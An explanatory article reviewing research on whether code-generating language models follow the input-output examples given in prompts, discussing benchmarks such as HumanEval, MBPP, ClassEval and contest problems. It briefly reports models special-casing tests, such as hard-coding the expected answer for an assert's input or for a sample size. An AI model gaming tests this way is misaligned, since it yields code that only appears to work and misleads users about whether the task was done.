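# Do Code-Generating Language Models Respect the Input-Output Examples They Are Given?

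## Examples as part of a program's specification

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next, can write computer programs from requests in ordinary language. A request often includes a description of what the program should do and a few examples, each pairing an input with the output the program should return. The description and examples together make up the specification. Whether a model's program agrees with both is an empirical question.

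Programmers include examples because short descriptions leave choices open. "Remove duplicates from a list" fits both a program that keeps the values in their original order and one that sorts them. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) use this illustration in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* and observe that tests can specify output order, boundary behaviour or tie-breaking more precisely than a short description. An example is a partial specification that a computer can check, partial because it covers only one of a great many inputs.

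In a smaller case, the description is "return the index of the largest value", and the stated example, meaning an example written into the prompt, is `largest_index([4, 9, 9, 1]) → 2`. Python counts positions from zero, so the two nines are at positions 1 and 2. The description allows either position, but only the later one matches the example. The simplest rule that fits is "return the last such index". A rule that returned the index of the second of several tied values would fit too, so the example doesn't fully determine the rule. Liang and colleagues include this ambiguity, first or last index among tied maxima, as one of the 20 in their experiments.

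### HumanEval and MBPP

Much of the evidence on code generation comes from two datasets that appeared in 2021, and they present examples differently.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval together with Codex, an OpenAI model that had received further training on public code. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Its makers wrote them by hand, because public code already contained solutions to many existing exercises. Each prompt gives the first line of a Python function and a docstring, which is the comment under that line that documents the function. In the problem `incr_list`, for instance, the docstring has a one-line description (add 1 to every element of a list) followed by two calls with their results, laid out as they would look in an interactive Python session. In that style the running case would read:

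```python
def largest_index(xs):
    """Return the index of the largest value.

    >>> largest_index([4, 9, 9, 1])
    2
    """
```

*PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) found examples in 97.6% of the prompts, all but four, and *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors Made by Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 2.7 per prompt. Some examples use an arrow, some imitate a terminal and some are ordinary sentences. Thureck and colleagues note that in two prompts the examples use a different function signature from the one the model has to complete.

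MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, comes from Google. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had crowdworkers write 974 short tasks, each with a description (usually one sentence), a solution and three test cases. The prompt shows the test cases as `assert` statements, lines of Python that stop the program with an error if a condition is false. One task asks for a function to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, and its asserts require `False` for 70 and 23 and `True` for 73. A stated example in this executable form is a visible test. The running case would become:

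```python
assert largest_index([4, 9, 9, 1]) == 2
```

The datasets also differ in how they grade. HumanEval runs the generated function against hidden tests, which the model does not see, although they can include the calls from the docstring. The original MBPP grades with the same three asserts that it prints in the prompt. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) translated both datasets into 18 other programming languages for *MultiPL-E*. They considered hidden tests a significantly better method, so they removed the asserts from the MBPP prompts and kept them for grading. They then had to add a function signature to every prompt, because without the asserts a model could not know what to call the function. Some of the information in a visible test is therefore about names and arguments rather than the rule the function should follow. Visible grading tests also cause a problem for systems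 that generate several programs and select or repair them by running the tests in the prompt, because, as *PaT* (2026) points out, these systems are using the same tests that will grade their answers.

### Agreeing with an example

Let *C* be a generated program and (*i*, *o*) a stated example with input *i* and output *o*. The program agrees with the example if *C*(*i*) = *o*, and contradicts it if *C* returns anything else or fails to run on *i*.

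It is easy to check whether a program agrees with an example, but agreement alone is little evidence of why it agrees. The table shows four programs for the running case, with the stated example and two inputs that could serve as hidden tests if the intended rule is "last such index".

| Program | `[4, 9, 9, 1]` (stated: 2) | `[7, 3, 7]` (hidden: 2) | `[5, 1, 1, 1]` (hidden: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
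| Returns the first index of the maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the last index of the maximum | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Returns `len(xs)//2` | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Returns 2 if the input is `[4, 9, 9, 1]`, otherwise the first index | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first-index program satisfies the description but contradicts the example. The last-index program satisfies both. The program `len(xs)//2` matches the example by coincidence, because it returns the middle position regardless of the values, and that position is 2 in a list of four. The final program special-cases the example by checking for the test input and returning the expected answer.

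Models have written programs that correspond to each of these cases. For example, Cassano and colleagues print a Codex solution that contradicts an example in its prompt. The HumanEval problem asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, with `None` where there is no such number. The docstring states that `[2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]` should give `(None, 1)`. The program crashes on this input because it replaces the empty list of negatives with `None` and then tries to take the maximum of `None`, which is an error in Python.

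Austin and colleagues found accidental agreement in MBPP. One task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution from their best model passed the three asserts, but when they looked at the code, the sampled solutions deleted every occurrence. No string in the asserts contained the character more than twice, so both rules gave the same results. To measure how common this was, they wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of the 50 by the original tests and 29 by the harder ones as well, so they estimated that roughly 12% of apparent solutions were wrong. The sample is small, but it gives the order of magnitude.

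The same work contains an early case of special-casing. In one task, the model had to write a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on), and the asserts required `True` for 383 and `False` for 254 and 200. The model wrote a function that returns `True` for 383 and `False` for everything else. Austin and colleagues described such cases as very occasional.

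### When the description and the example conflict

Suppose the stated output in the running case were 3. Position 3 holds 1, the smallest value in the list, so the example would conflict with the description, which asks for the index of the largest value. Only a program that special-cased this input could reproduce the example and follow the description everywhere else. A reader could reconcile the two by counting positions from one, which would put the second nine at position 3. That reading goes against the Python meaning of "index", but it shows that a judgement of conflict can depend on an unwritten convention.

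Benchmarks also contain conflicts that arise by mistake. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, found an incorrect input-output pair in 1.5% of the HumanEval prompts they sampled. The pair they show is borderline, because the docstring has a blank line where they expected `None`, and an interactive Python session prints nothing for `None`. MBPP needed more repair. Austin and colleagues checked and edited part of it by hand, and in 100 problems that they compared with the originals, the edits had changed the text of 56% and the test cases of 30%. The faults included odd function signatures, missing detail and expected outputs that relied on an operation the description never mentioned. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) adds that wrong tests and ambiguous descriptions penalise models for reasonable interpretations.

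In working software, the tests may be older or newer than the request. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) points out that tests are precise and executable but may still be incomplete, stale or erroneous. A programmer who finds that an example conflicts with the request therefore cannot assume that the example is correct.

### Hidden tests and pass@1

The usual score in this literature is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes every test used for grading. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate *n* programs for each task (they used 200), count the *c* that pass, and compute the probability that a random draw of *k* from the *n* includes at least one that passes. For *k* = 1 this is *c*/*n*, averaged over the tasks. Codex's pass@1 on HumanEval was 28.8%.

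The score is only as reliable as the tests used to compute it. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus, a tool that generates new inputs and takes the expected outputs from a reference solution. It raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764.1. GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that returned the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, and the original inputs were too short to reveal the error. EvalPlus also covers MBPP, where it increased the number of tests per task from 3 to 105, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026). Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's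 own reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999.

Even a thorough hidden test suite does not measure agreement with the stated examples. If the hidden tests for `largest_index` contained no ties, the first-index program would pass them all while contradicting the one example in its prompt. A program can also reproduce every stated example and fail on a hidden edge case. Measuring whether models respect examples therefore requires running the examples separately. A version of HumanEval on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, allows this because it stores the example tests and the grading tests in different fields.

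### Search and sampling

Computer scientists were generating programs from examples long before language models, and they treated the examples as hard constraints. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) gives the standard formulation. The system receives inputs *X*₁, *X*₂, … with outputs *Y*₁, *Y*₂, … and looks for a program ρ in some language such that ρ(*X*ᵢ) = *Y*ᵢ for every *i*. The simplest version enumerates candidates and rejects any that fail an example. FlashFill, the system in Microsoft Excel that learns text edits from a few filled-in cells, can construct programs consistent with the examples quickly because its designers restricted it to a small special-purpose language built to allow this.

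If such a search is given the running example and a language that contains the programs in the table, it will reject the first-index program but not `len(xs)//2`. If it returns a program, that program is guaranteed to match the examples, but not to be right on other inputs. *The First Prompt Counts the Most!* (2024) similarly notes that code generated from examples may fit every one and still not implement the function the user wanted.

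A language model offers no such assurance. It produces a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far, including the example. The example can make the last-index program much more likely, but it does not rule out the first-index program, because no step of the generation runs the code and compares the result with 2. A model may trace the example in writing before it answers, but the trace is also generated text and can be wrong.

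The examples can be enforced after generation by running the programs and discarding those that fail, and the effect is sometimes large. For APPS, a collection of coding problems that come with three examples each, Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 programs per problem from Codex and kept only those that passed all three. On the introductory problems, pass@1 rose from 4.14% to 22.78%. For pass@1 to rise that much, a great many of the discarded programs must have contradicted an example. Li and Ellis found that even a model they had trained to write programs from examples essentially never produced a correct program on the first try, and needed tens or hundreds of samples with the examples as a filter. These models are now old, and a coding agent that can run its own code can apply the filter itself. But filtering is still a separate step, and it does not show how the model used the examples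 while writing the program.

### Three views of what models do with examples

There are three views on this question. The first is that models combine the examples in the prompt with the description to write a program that reproduces the examples, an ability called specification reasoning. In the running case, they would write a program that returns the last index. The second is that models ignore an example when the description has a familiar reading, and write a program that returns the first index because code for finding a maximum usually does. The third is that capable models put tests above the description, and would write a program that returns 3 for `[4, 9, 9, 1]` if the stated output were 3, special-casing the input if necessary.

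## The view that models use the examples they are given

The most direct evidence for this view comes from giving a model the same request with and without an example. If the program improves when the example is added, the model must have used something in it. *CodeMind* (Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand, 2024) uses this comparison to measure specification reasoning, and its results are the best support for the view. The paper treats specification reasoning as a separate ability from execution prediction, in which a model predicts what a given program returns. It measures specification reasoning because training teaches models to associate descriptions with code, so a model might write a correct program because the description is familiar, without using the example.

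The work has gone through two versions, which define success differently.

### True, missing and false examples

In the first version, from February 2024, a model succeeds if its program passes the one example in the prompt. Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand ran MBPP and HumanEval tasks with a true example, with no example, and with a false example whose output they had changed. Each time they checked the program against the true output. In the running case, the false prompt might contain `largest_index([4, 9, 9, 1]) → 0`, but the program would still have to return 2 to pass. GPT-4 had these scores:

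| Example in the prompt | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90.69% | 91.98% |
| None | 72.13% | 88.27% |
| False | 68.14% | 83.95% |

The results fall in the order this view predicts. The middle row shows that GPT-4 would have matched most of the examples without seeing them, so only the difference between the first two rows, 18.6 percentage points on MBPP and 3.7 on HumanEval, can count as an effect of the example.

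When the prompt for an MBPP task included one true example, 38 of GPT-4's 408 programs gave the wrong result on that example. A search that ran each candidate program on the example would have rejected all 38. Some of these tasks may be faulty, since MBPP contains known errors, but the result still means that even one clear example did not reliably constrain GPT-4.

The results with false examples are harder to interpret. A model that always reproduced the stated output would have scored close to zero, because that output was wrong. GPT-4 scored only four points lower with a false example than with no example, so it usually did not adopt the false output. It may have detected that the output did not fit the description, or it may have made little use of the output at all.

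Some weaker models did better with a false example than with none. A wrong output cannot have taught them the right rule, so the benefit probably came from other parts of the example. For instance, `largest_index([4, 9, 9, 1]) → 0` is false, but it still shows that the function takes one list and returns an integer. This information about format may explain part of the difference between the datasets, because a HumanEval prompt already gives the function's name and arguments. GPT-4 also had less room to improve on HumanEval, but its gain was smaller there even as a share of the programs that failed without an example, at about a third compared with two thirds on MBPP.

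### A stricter definition

The revised version of *CodeMind* gives a model no credit for an example it would have matched anyway. Let *S* be the description and *t* = (*i*, *o*) a test with input *i* and output *o*. The model writes one program from the description alone, `C_S`, and another from the description and the test, `C_{S+t}`. It succeeds at specification reasoning if

`C_S(i) ≠ o` and `C_{S+t}(i) = o`.

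In the running case, a model would succeed if it returned 1 when given only the description and 2 when also given the example.

The score that Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand compute differs slightly from this definition, because it uses the full set of grading tests, *T*:

`S_SR = (1 − Pass(C_S, T)) × Pass(C_{S+t}, T)`

`Pass` is 1 if the program passes every test in *T* and 0 otherwise. A task therefore counts if the model failed it without the example and solved it with the example. Requiring the program to pass every test excludes one such as `len(xs)//2`, which matches the running example by coincidence but would fail other tests.

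But the score can also count a change that the example did not cause. Suppose the stated example were `largest_index([3, 8, 5]) → 1`, which has no tie. The first-index program already matches it, so the model cannot meet the written definition. If the model still switched to the last-index program after seeing this example, and the grading tests contained ties, it would score 1. The switch would have been luck, because the example contains no information about ties. Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand ran the open models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next token. This reduces random variation between runs, but any change to a prompt can still change the program.

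### Checking the combined score

To compare models across a whole benchmark, *CodeMind* combines the results into a single number:

`R_SR = P × e^(sum of S_SR over all tasks)`

Here *P* is the share of tasks the model solves from the description alone. The exponential is meant to reward a model for each extra task it solves when given an example.

The formula as printed cannot have produced the reported results. Its exponent is a count, so four extra tasks would multiply *P* by about 55, but Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand state that the score lies between 0 and 1. The reported values fit if the exponent is the share of tasks gained. For example, the instruction-tuned CodeLlama-13b solved 46.34% of HumanEval's 164 tasks without an example and has an `R_SR` of 47.49%. Four gained tasks give 0.4634 × e^(4/164) ≈ 0.475. This reading also keeps the score between 0 and 1, because a model can gain at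 most the share of tasks it had failed, 1 − *P*, and *P* × e^(1−*P*) never exceeds 1.

Even with this correction, `R_SR` is a poor measure of how well a model uses examples, because it ignores tasks that the model solved without the example but failed with it. The base version of CodeLlama-13b, without instruction tuning, fell from 31.10% to 29.88% on HumanEval when it received an example, but its `R_SR` is 32.29%. DeepSeek-Coder-Base-6.7b fell from 50.61% to 48.17%, but its `R_SR` is 53.45%.

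The score also depends heavily on *P*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an `R_SR` of 96.95% on HumanEval, which equals its pass@1 without examples. It gained no tasks when given examples, so the score is no evidence of specification reasoning.

Two of the reported `R_SR` values are also slightly inconsistent with the pass@1 figures. On ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, GPT-4 Turbo's pass@1 rose by 8.3 points, so it gained at least 8.3% of the tasks and should have an `R_SR` of at least 66.8%, but the reported value is 66.13%. StarCoder2's value is too low for the same reason. The pass@1 figures are a better basis than `R_SR` for judging the effect of examples.

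### What one example changed

In the revised experiment, Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand tested 13 models on HumanEval and ClassEval. They chose a test at random, added it to the prompt, and graded the resulting code on all the tests. In ClassEval, the model writes a method of a class, and the prompt includes the surrounding class.

The example made little difference on HumanEval, where pass@1 rose by an average of 0.94 points. Seven models improved, three stayed the same and three got worse. On ClassEval, all 13 models improved, by about ten points on average. Repeating the experiment with different test inputs gave similar averages, so the pattern does not seem to depend on which examples were chosen.

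The three newest models all made large gains on ClassEval when given one example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 78.29% to 94.15%, DeepSeek-R1 from 72.44% to 90.98% and o4-mini from 70.98% to 88.78%. The much weaker CodeLlama-Base-13b gained about as much, rising from 25.85% to 42.20%. `R_SR` depends on the number of tasks gained, so one can estimate from it how many tasks each model gained and lost. The percentages fit a total of 410 methods.

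| Model on ClassEval | Failed without example | Gained with example | Lost with example | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Base-13b | 304 | 69 | 2 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Inst-33b | 197 | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 113 | 82 | 6 | 73% |
| o4-mini | 119 | 91 | 18 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89 | 69 | 4 | 78% |

Given a single example, the three reasoning models repaired about three quarters of their failures. This is strong evidence that current models can take information from an example and use it in a program. They are not necessarily three times as good at this as the older models, because the models failed on different tasks. A weak model fails many methods that are too hard for it, and an example may not help with those, whereas a strong model's failures are more likely to come from prompts that left out something it needed.

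In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that many ClassEval tasks had incomplete or inconsistent docstrings, wrong type annotations and mismatched function signatures. After they repaired the descriptions and tests, the share of completely correct classes rose by an average of eight percentage points when models wrote a whole class at once, without the additional tests. For Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 25% to 57%. Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand suspect that ambiguous descriptions explain why examples helped more on ClassEval than on HumanEval.

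In one of their cases, ClassEval_4, the model has to complete a class that stores student records by writing a method described as "Get all students who have any score below 60". The class begins with an empty dictionary called `students`, and the prompt does not explain how its records are organised. GPT-4 Turbo wrote code that looked for courses and scores directly under each student's name. In the real data, the name leads to a record with the student's name, grade and major, and the scores are one level further down. The program therefore compared text with the number 60, which causes an error in Python.

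The added test contains several complete student records, including one for Bob, who scored 50 in physics, and the expected output is `['Bob']`. With this test in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a program that looked up `courses` in each record and then checked the scores. The program passed all five tests. The model also wrote out a check of its answer, going through the students one by one and concluding that only Bob had a score below 60.

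GPT-4 Turbo clearly used the example, because it could not have known the structure of the records otherwise. But it did not need the example to correct its reading of the rule, since "below 60" was already clear and the input alone showed where to find the scores. The written check is more suggestive because it uses the expected output, but *CodeMind* prompts models to work step by step, and the check might have come after the model had already produced the right program. Telling these possibilities apart requires matched prompts that include the inputs and leave out the outputs.

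The case is therefore weaker evidence about `largest_index`, where the format is obvious and the example matters only because its output rules out the more familiar program.

### Test-driven prompting

Programmers who practise test-driven development write the tests first and then write code to pass them. Several groups have adapted this to language models by putting tests in the prompt. In *Test-Driven Development for Code Generation*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) first had the model try each task from the description alone. If its program failed, it tried again with the public tests in the prompt. If that failed too, the system ran the tests, gave the model advice based on the errors and let it repair the program, up to five times.

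The experiment used MBPP, HumanEval and 1,100 problems from CodeChef, a competitive programming site. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end of each stage, as measured by additional hidden tests.

| Model and dataset | Description only | With tests in the prompt | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, MBPP | 69.67% | 82.45% | 87.71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval | 78.66% | 87.81% | 93.30% |
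| GPT-4 Turbo, CodeChef | 23.00% | 26.09% | 30.27% |
| Llama 3 70B, MBPP | 46.37% | 75.94% | — |
| Llama 3 70B, HumanEval | 62.20% | 75.61% | — |

For Llama 3, repair brought the totals to 84.96% on MBPP and 84.15% on HumanEval. In each of the four MBPP and HumanEval comparisons, putting tests in the prompt added more than repair did. A program that merely special-cased the public tests would be unlikely to pass the hidden ones, so the improvements must mostly reflect better programs.

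The size of the improvement is less certain. Mathews and Nagappan added tests only after a failure and kept every earlier success, so the tests could never lower a score. But when they varied the number of tests in a separate experiment, accuracy generally rose with more tests, while the model failed some tasks it had solved with fewer. In the *CodeMind* figures, too, DeepSeek-Coder-Inst-33b appears to have lost 24 ClassEval tasks while gaining 69.

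Mathews and Nagappan also read the programs to see what had changed. In some MBPP tasks, the logic was already right and adding the tests only corrected the function's signature. In others, the tests led the model to a different formula, a more exact text pattern or the right treatment of an edge case. This second group of changes affects the program's behaviour and is closer to what proponents of the first view mean by using an example.

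GPT-4 Turbo sometimes wrote programs that failed at least one public test even when the tests were in its prompt. On MBPP, it passed the public tests on 80.5% of tasks without seeing them, and on another 12.0% when it could see them. Including the tests therefore eliminated about three fifths of the original failures on MBPP and just under half on HumanEval.

More recent work has also found that examples help. *StoryCoder* (2026) rewrites programming problems as short narratives. Removing the sample inputs and outputs lowered accuracy for both the narratives and the baseline prompts. Baseline accuracy fell by 14.2 percentage points on average.

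Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, collected tasks that a model had failed ten times out of ten. They let the model correct its code using the test errors, then had it rewrite the original prompt so that it would lead to a correct program. They compared the old and new prompts and derived ten guidelines, one of which is to include input-output examples. The model had already seen the failing tests when it rewrote the prompt, so it could pick exactly the example it needed, while an ordinary user would have to guess. The 50 practitioners in their survey considered such examples useful but said they used them less often than other improvements, such as specifying the input and output format.

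*Tests as Prompt* (2025) uses test code as the prompt for 1,000 tasks. One test requires a web page to make an API call exactly once and then display the words "Comment added successfully". A model is unlikely to produce that exact message without reading the test. But the paper also identifies instruction following as a key weakness, so a model that relies on the tests for the requirements may still miss some of them.

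### TiCoder and user-approved tests

Users often do not know in advance which example to give a model. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a system that looks for a useful one. It prompts the model for many programs and tests, runs every test on every program, and shows the user a test that some programs pass and others fail. The user says whether the test is right. TiCoder then removes the programs that conflict with the user's answer and can show the user another test.

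*Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists". Programs written for this request differ in whether they keep duplicates. The user rejects a test whose expected output contains a duplicate, which makes clear that each shared element should appear only once.

TiCoder chooses which test to show by counting the programs that pass and fail each one, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. Suppose the model has written 100 programs for `largest_index`, of which 60 return the first index of the largest value and 40 return the last. The test `[4, 9, 9, 1] → 2` scores 40/60, or about 0.67. A test without ties, which all 100 programs pass, scores 0. TiCoder would show the test with the tie, and either answer from the user would remove at least 40 programs.

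Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, measured the benefit with a simulated user who always answered according to the reference solution. One answer raised GPT-4-32k from 67.13% to 81.56% on MBPP and from 60.72% to 76.10% on HumanEval. They first removed the docstring examples from HumanEval so that the model could not copy them as tests. These results are an upper limit because the simulated user never made mistakes. In a separate study, 15 programmers were roughly twice as likely to judge generated code correctly when they used TiCoder.

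These improvements show that the model had often written a correct program among its 100 attempts, and that one well-chosen example was enough to find it. They are not evidence that the model itself used the approved test, because TiCoder only filters programs that the model has already written.

Fakhoury and colleagues also put the tests in the prompt, which does measure the model's own use of them. They told GPT-4-32k to write a program that passed these tests, which they had taken from the set they used to grade the program.

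| Tests in the prompt | MBPP pass@1 | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.13% | 60.72% |
| One | 78.26% | 65.25% |
| All | 80.88% | 70.39% |

The tests helped on both datasets. But with every grading test in the prompt, about 19% of the MBPP programs and 30% of the HumanEval programs still failed at least one of them. This is a much clearer failure than missing a hidden edge case, because the model had the exact input and answer. Five attempts raised the pass rates to 91.58% on MBPP and 86.99% on HumanEval, so GPT-4-32k could write a passing program in many of these cases but did not do so reliably.

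### Newer models and whole classes

Newer models do considerably better. In the study of classes by Liang, Ying and colleagues, eight models wrote each class one method at a time. Each prompt included the method's description and a few visible tests, usually four. The system ran these tests on the first program and allowed up to three repairs if any failed. It then graded the finished class on hidden tests.

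With this procedure, the share of completely correct classes rose by 12 to 26 percentage points over the best result without the visible tests. gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, improved the most, from 45% to 71%. The share of the methods it wrote that passed the hidden tests rose from 73.44% to 91.02%.

That 17.6-point increase most plausibly came from gpt-oss-120B using the tests while writing its first program. Repair can explain only a small part of it, because just 15 of the model's 412 methods (3.6%) needed repair. A repaired method can also help other methods that call it, but most of the improvement must have come before the system reported any errors. Writing methods one at a time is also an unlikely explanation, because the model did much worse when it worked that way without the tests. The repaired descriptions already included some examples, so the tests added to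 the benefit of those examples.

The share of methods needing repair also fairly directly measures how often a first program contradicts a visible test. It was 3.6% for gpt-oss-120B, between 7% and 8% for DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3 Flash and the two largest Qwen3 models, and 24% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Some of these failures may have come from an earlier method that the new one had to call. Even so, the better models passed all the visible tests on the first attempt for more than 90% of methods, without running any code.

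## The view that models pass over examples for a familiar reading

Some programs still contradict an example. Proponents of the second view attribute them to the model's default reading, the interpretation it adopts when it has no example.

Generated programs that contradict the given examples are easy to find, especially in programming contests, but it is harder to find cases where a familiar reading of the problem was clearly the cause. A model can also fail an example because it does not know how to solve the problem or makes a coding mistake.

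### AlphaCode's filter

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests. A contest problem has a long description followed by examples (1.7 on average in the paper's test set), and a solution must also pass hidden tests. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each problem, ran them on the examples and discarded every program that failed. It then submitted at most ten of the rest.

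The filter discarded about 99% of the programs. For the largest model, which had 41 billion parameters, an average of 0.73% of programs passed all the examples, and the rest contradicted at least one. On nine of the 117 problems in this experiment, none of the million programs passed.

These figures overstate how often the model would have contradicted the examples in a single best attempt, because Li, Choi and colleagues wanted varied programs. They requested half in Python and half in C++, put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts, and sampled at a relatively high temperature. The count also includes programs with syntax errors. Still, even on the problems the largest model eventually solved, only 1.47% of its programs passed the examples.

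AlphaCode did benefit from the examples when writing programs. When the researchers removed them from the prompts of a smaller model, the share of problems it solved fell from 13.5% to 10.4%. The model also responded to the problem descriptions. When the researchers reworded some problems to ask for the opposite, the share of programs that solved the original problem fell from 17.1% to 0.1%. A model that only reproduced solutions to familiar-looking problems should have been much less sensitive to this change.

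### o3-mini and the sample inputs

For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems from leading contests and recruited olympiad medallists to study why programs failed. The medallists examined 125 rejected submissions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and 125 from human contestants of similar rating. They labelled the cause of each failure and marked a program "Fails Sample" if it did not pass the examples in the problem statement.

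o3-mini received this mark 45 more times than the humans did. At least 45 of its 125 rejected submissions, or 36%, therefore failed an example that was in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model made incomplete use of the information it had.

The comparison with humans is weak evidence for this, because the contestants could run their programs on the examples before submitting and o3-mini could not. A contestant who misread a problem would often catch and fix the mistake, so the faulty program would never be among the rejected submissions. Zheng and colleagues expect models with access to a terminal to fail far fewer samples, but they did not count such failures.

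The 36% also applies only to rejected submissions. In the benchmark's main evaluation, o3-mini solved 77.5% of the easy problems and 16.9% of the medium ones on the first attempt.

Many of the sample failures probably came from choosing the wrong algorithm, which can make a program fail an example that the model read correctly. Compared with the humans, o3-mini made 34 more errors in algorithm logic and 25 fewer in implementation logic, and none of its submissions had an input or output format error.

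A related model, o3-mini-high, sometimes relied too heavily on the sample in interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge. For one problem from a 2025 championship, it wrote a program that queried the judge only when *n* was 3, the size used in the sample, and printed a fixed pattern for every other size. The model wrote that this was almost certainly wrong on many hidden inputs. Its program plainly used the sample but did not solve the general problem.

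### Later results on contest examples

Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, tested GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 problems from the contest site Codeforces. Each model wrote one program per problem, which had to pass up to three public tests. The problems come from CodeContests, the dataset that AlphaCode's developers released. Its public tests appear to be the examples in the problem statements, although Jha and Jha call them pretests. If so, the pass rate directly measures agreement with the stated examples.

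| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.0% | 62.2% |
| Plan and proof first | 36.8% | 63.5% |

Some failures were unrelated to the examples. The models were limited to 2,048 tokens, which cut off some of Claude's answers, and 31 of Claude's 115 failures in the planning condition were compile errors. If we count only programs that finished in time but printed the wrong output, Claude failed on 80 problems (25%) and GPT-4o on 183 (58%). These counts may be slightly too high, because the grader required an exact match and some contest problems accept several answers.

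GPT-4o did worse when it wrote a plan first. Jha and Jha attribute this to the model often choosing a plausible but incorrect method and then following it in the code. If they are right, the plan influenced the program more than the examples did. They based this explanation on reading the programs and did not test it experimentally.

*X-Coder* (2026) describes something similar in one trace of a model's written reasoning. The model noted that the sample required an output of 3 for *n* = 4, then gave up on deriving a solution and tried to recall what it called a known accepted submission from another programming language. This is a single trace, but it shows that a model can mention an example and then write a program without working from it.

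### Measuring example consistency

Contest problems are often hard, so they are a poor place to look for the effect of a familiar reading. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, studied much easier tasks whose descriptions have more than one meaning. They introduced a measure called example consistency. For a program *P* and *m* stated examples, each with an input *x*ᵢ and an output *y*ᵢ, it is

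`EC(P) = (number of examples for which P(x_i) = y_i) / m`

A model can write different programs for the same prompt, so Jia and colleagues sample 20 and put programs that behave alike into the same cluster. They decide which programs behave alike by running them on inputs that the model generates. The example consistency of the model's response as a whole is the average over clusters, weighted by the share of programs in each:

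`EC = sum over clusters c of share(c) × EC(c)`

Suppose 15 of 20 programs for `largest_index` return the first index and five return the last. Only those five pass the stated example, so the example consistency is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

They also measure how much the programs disagree with one another, using semantic entropy:

`SE = −(sum over clusters c of share(c) × log share(c))`

Semantic entropy is zero when all the programs behave alike and rises as they spread over more clusters. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, treats a description as ambiguous only if its semantic entropy is above zero, so it misses the important case in which every program implements the same wrong reading.

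One task asks for a program that deletes "repeating" connections between nodes in a graph. This could mean deleting every copy of a connection that appears more than once, or deleting all but the first copy. For a list containing A–B, A–B and B–C, the program would return only B–C on the first reading, but A–B and B–C on the second. The example given with the task supports the first reading.

Jia and colleagues sampled 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3. All 20 kept the first copy, so they agreed with each other (zero semantic entropy) and failed the example (zero example consistency). When the description also said to keep only connections that appear exactly once, DeepSeek-V3 consistently wrote the correct program.

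This is the best single case for the second view. Removing duplicates usually means keeping one copy, and the model followed that meaning every time, even though the example ruled it out. The task was well within the model's ability, since it succeeded when the description was corrected.

Another task asks for a program that will "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". In 90% of samples, DeepSeek-V3's program swapped the case of the consonants only, although the example showed that it should swap every letter's case and then replace the vowels. Adding "Additionally" between the two instructions raised the share of correct programs from 10% to 100%.

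### Rewriting the description to match the examples

Jia and colleagues built SpecFix, a system that makes such corrections automatically. It uses the examples to infer which program the user probably wants, then changes the description so that the model will write that program.

SpecFix first samples 20 programs, clusters them and runs them on the examples. If any cluster passes every example, SpecFix selects the largest such cluster and rejects the others. If no cluster passes, it takes a program from the largest cluster and asks the model to repair it, supplying the failed example with the expected and actual outputs. It then selects the repaired program.

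The model then receives the selected and rejected programs with their outputs, and makes the smallest change to the description that would favour the selected program. SpecFix samples 20 new programs from the revised description to check whether the measures have improved. It repeats the process up to three times.

For the repeated connections, no sampled program passed the example, so SpecFix had to repair one. For the task about vowels and case, a tenth of the sampled programs passed, so SpecFix could select one of those.

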